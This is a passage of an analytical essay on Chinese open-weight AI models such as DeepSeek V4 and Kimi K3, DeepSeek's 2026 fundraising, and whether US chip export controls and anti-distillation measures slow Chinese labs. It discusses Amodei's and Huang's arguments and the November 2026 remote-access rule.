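"Overreaction" holds up well as a judgment on Nvidia's prospects in 2025. But Siegler also observed that DeepSeek had helped China take the lead in open-weight models, particularly once Meta gave up on its Llama line and started again. That lead mattered more than his word "hiccup" suggests.

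### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. By June, US tech firms were turning to it because American AI had become so expensive, according to *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* (Hale, 2026).

Then on July 16 Moonshot, a Beijing startup, launched Kimi K3. On Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, K3 came first for front-end coding, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that in the general text ranking K3 tied Sol and beat the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier weeks earlier. Moonshot priced K3 well below those models. User votes are a loose measure of ability, but K3 also came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Max. At least on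 these rankings, the lag of six or seven months had shrunk a lot.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* described Moonshot's K3 as the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1. According to the article, DeepSeek caught up in January 2025 by switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies did, while Moonshot caught up by scaling known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. That makes K3's progress harder to dismiss as lucky release timing.

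Kantrowitz and Roy discussed K3 on the Big Technology Podcast. Their topics included what advantages OpenAI and Anthropic had left and whether the price of frontier intelligence was about to drop. A drop would go against what Amodei had told Kantrowitz a year before, that the price of the best model would probably hold. Another topic, "It's all about the product now", echoed the January 2025 headline.

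Measures of how far customers had switched differ widely. In mid-July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The business spending platform Ramp found a much smaller change among its customers, Fortune (2026) reported. Of those that paid for AI, 6.1% paid for services that host open models in July, up from 4.5% in January, and Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

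OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch models, and its data excludes what companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp's figure leaves out businesses that run open models on their own machines. The two also aren't directly comparable, because OpenRouter's data is based on tokens and Ramp's on dollars. One investor predicted to Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of businesses' queries, leaving perhaps 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic. If every query used the same number of tokens and the prices were those of R1 and o1, that 5% would still account for about 59% of the revenue. The US labs can therefore keep most of the revenue even if they lose most of the traffic, provided their best models stay clearly ahead on hard problems.

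US companies have responded partly by releasing open models themselves. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that OpenAI and Google now offer open-weight families while keeping their most capable systems closed. After K3, both joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing a letter that urged Washington not to restrict open weights, but Anthropic declined. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Amodei wrote that he had never advocated a ban but acknowledged that one would shield Anthropic and other US labs from competition. That acknowledgment is hard to reconcile with his description of open source as a red herring, unless he meant only that openness is no indication of a model's quality.

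### DeepSeek raises money

DeepSeek became a more conventional and much better funded company in 2026. Its first outside round, in June, raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion, including roughly 20 billion yuan of Liang Wenfeng's own money, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). The round that appeared in company records in November was about twice as large, at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). State investors supplied about 27% of it, up from 2% in June, according to a report by The Information that DoNews (2026) summarized. The records also list China Mobile, China Telecom and the social media company Xiaohongshu as investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

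DeepSeek's registered capital rose by about 21% when the new investors' partnership joined, according to National Business Daily (2026). If the partnership holds all of that increase, it owns about 17% of the company, which would value DeepSeek at roughly $90 billion. Anthropic went public the same week at more than $1.2 trillion, about 13 times as much. Liang still controls about 75% of DeepSeek, and the company has hired the bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, according to Huxiu (2026).

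Accounts differ on why the round grew so large. China Money Network, citing Bloomberg, says DeepSeek was aiming to raise around 50 billion yuan until investor demand surged after its latest model. According to The Information, DeepSeek doubled its target partway through because it wanted protection in case the AI bubble burst, and because Nvidia's high-end chips kept getting more expensive.

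## Whether export controls on chips work, from R1 to the rules of November 2026

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just within the limits of US export rules. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, began requiring a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that were fast at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's H100 met both criteria. The H800 matched it in arithmetic but had slower connections, so Nvidia could sell it to Chinese companies without a license.

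They could do so for about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rule that October. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the agency changed the criteria for which chips need a license and extended the requirement to sales anywhere in the world to companies based in restricted countries. Nvidia could then no longer sell China the H800, but it could still sell the weaker H20.

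### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Siegler ended the essay that led to Kantrowitz's bonus episode by suggesting that the restrictions "may have created a cauldron of innovation". On this view, the US helped create the rival it was trying to hold back, because DeepSeek couldn't buy as many of the best chips as it wanted and had to get more out of the chips it had.

V3 fits this account in some respects. It uses a mixture of experts, while Meta, which could buy as many H100s as it could afford, trained Llama 3.1 without one. But Google researchers published work on mixture-of-experts models years before the US restricted any AI chips, and saving memory and arithmetic is useful on any hardware. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek try harder, but DeepSeek would have had good reasons to do most of what it did even with plenty of chips.

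Even if scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient, the controls would have backfired only if that gain outweighed both the chips it lost and what its rivals learned from its papers. DeepSeek published its methods, and a US lab with more chips can use them too.

### Amodei's case for the controls

Days after the selloff, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls even more important. He began with an invented example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A discovery that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Amodei guessed that such discoveries, together with better hardware, were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold each year.

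In his account, a smarter model is worth so much that when training gets cheaper, labs spend as much as before, or more, to train a better one. Demand for chips therefore doesn't fall, and the country with more chips still gets further.

Amodei then argued that DeepSeek was roughly where this trend predicted. He judged V3 to be close to US models 7 to 10 months older. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and he expected a model of its quality to cost a third to a quarter as much by January 2025. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, which he thought accounted for another halving, so it would be normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

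His figures allow a rough check. A fourfold yearly decline cuts costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over 7 to 10 months, and adjusting for quality raises that to between 4.5 and 6.3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3's $5.6 million final run, which is on trend. If it cost $40 million, the ratio is 7.2 and DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend.

The result depends heavily on the fourfold guess. Amodei's team had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 would have been ahead of the trend even if Sonnet had cost only $20 million.

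Amodei also rejected the idea that the controls had forced DeepSeek to innovate. He cited the report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips and guessed that the major US labs had only two to three times as many. He acknowledged that the report might be wrong. If DeepSeek had only the few thousand chips it has documented, its results are more surprising and Siegler's explanation is more plausible.

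If DeepSeek really was so well supplied, the controls had not yet held it back much. Amodei replied that the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips, but hiding $100 billion worth would be much harder. Both countries would have such AI if China got millions of chips. Otherwise, the US and its allies would have it alone, at least for a while, and might use it to build even better AI and make their lead last.

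Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it gains from rules that hold them back. Amodei denied that the controls were a way to avoid competition, and had called for stronger ones before R1 came out. Most of his argument can be judged without trusting him, though outsiders had to take his word for Sonnet's cost. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* was more critical of the goal, which it described as living under all-powerful American-owned AI instead of Chinese-owned AI.

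One of Amodei's predictions did badly. He wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models only because spending on reinforcement learning was still low, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". Eighteen months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the best US models. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described US policy as at a crossroads. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap in October at about 3%, the lowest on record.

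But K3 doesn't refute his claim that chips decide who leads. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3's development. Moonshot rented this computing power because it could not import it.

### The question on Big Technology

Kantrowitz and Roy discussed the export controls again in late May 2025. The Big Technology Podcast show notes list three topics in a row: Nvidia's booming business, whether export restrictions on China were working, and DeepSeek's updated R1. The notes do not include the hosts' answer on whether the restrictions were working.

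The updated R1 was weak evidence that the controls had failed. Training the original R1 had taken so little computing beyond what V3 had required that DeepSeek could plausibly improve it again with chips it already had. The controls would matter more when DeepSeek needed a much larger cluster to train V3's successor.

US policy was loosening at the time. That month the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some chips to China by having officials judge each license application individually instead of presuming they would refuse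 it. Conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of what US customers received. US companies were buying so many chips that this cap could have let China obtain a great deal of computing power.

The hosts discussed the case against controls in April 2026, after Jensen Huang appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The notes for Big Technology Podcast's *Jensen On The Ropes, Sam Altman’s Conflicts, Allbirds’ GPU Pivot* describe Huang's performance as "pedestrian". They list his arguments about competing chipmakers and export controls, why such interviews put him in a tough place, and "What Jensen should've said", but don't explain what that was. One obvious difficulty for Huang is that Nvidia profits from selling to China, so listeners have as much reason to discount his case against controls as Amodei's case for them.

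Huang had called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had spurred Chinese chipmakers to develop faster. This is Siegler's argument applied to hardware, and it has some support. DeepSeek now runs its models on Huawei chips as well as Nvidia's, and Z.ai has partly switched on a data center that uses Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Yet Moonshot was still renting chips abroad to train its models, which suggests that Chinese chips were not yet an adequate replacement.

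### Copying answers instead of buying chips

Export controls also do little to stop distillation, because the model that supplies the answers runs on someone else's chips.

In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but gave no details. Bloomberg reported that in the fall of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. These reports were grounds for suspicion, but neither company published records that outsiders could check, and heavy use of an API does not show what a customer did with the answers. DeepSeek's explanation that its training data included web pages containing OpenAI answers could account for some resemblance between the models, but not for the reported API activity. Amodei took no position on the distillation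 claim in his essay.

US labs gave more specific figures in 2026. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Constantin reports that Anthropic tied more than 23 million of its exchanges to Moonshot, and that OpenAI accused Moonshot-linked users of trying to extract its models' reasoning.

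The News International also reports that in October 2026 DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally that they were three to six months behind the best US models, and that losing all access to distillation could stretch the lag to nine months. If the report is accurate, distillation was still helping DeepSeek in 2026, although that is weak evidence of how it trained V3 in 2024.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the US. In the second group they put smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments and espionage. They ask what the gap would look like if US labs slowed down. A lab that depends on copying stronger models would have less to copy, so a small gap today does not show that it could keep advancing alone.

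### The rule on overseas data centers

In November 2026, the US moved to restrict access to rented chips. Earlier rules had focused on where chips went and who received them, but a company can rent computing power without receiving any chips. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) was still reminding exporters that they needed a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.

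The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the center will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores and social media companies, are exempt.

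A second requirement covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will reach forbidden users. US-headquartered companies can still receive chips there without a license if the exporter meets reporting requirements. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) notes that the rule came a week after Huang's resignation heightened concern about Chinese access to Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia.

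Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on chips' operations per second and the precision of those operations. That is about 750 H100s. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would total about 2.7 times the threshold, while the 512 that DeepSeek used for R1 would fall below it. A lab could repeat V3's training on 750 chips, but it would take about five months instead of less than two.

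The rule therefore still allows work like DeepSeek's in 2024, provided other Chinese customers aren't using up the data center's allowance. It is a bigger obstacle to training today's largest models. Labs can't easily get around it by renting smaller clusters in several places, because the bureau counts linked data centers together. They could still use unlinked sites to serve customers, since that doesn't require all the chips to work on one task.

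### The reported delays

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai was behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times, 2026). The company had planned to release the model, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter blamed part of the delay on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

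Moonshot is more exposed because it rents computing abroad to train its models. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 around mid-2027. The News International reports that Moonshot canceled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Constantin adds that Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. Renting in Europe would only partly help, since the new threshold applies there too.

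The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two measures as threatening tactics Chinese developers have long relied on. But the US labs' own safeguards had partly caused the delay that had already happened, while the harm from the chip rule was still a forecast by anonymous insiders. The rule's effect will depend on how many licenses the bureau grants and how well it can tell who is really renting the chips.

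On November 23 Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm that, it may be a better example than V3 of the ingenuity under pressure that Siegler described.
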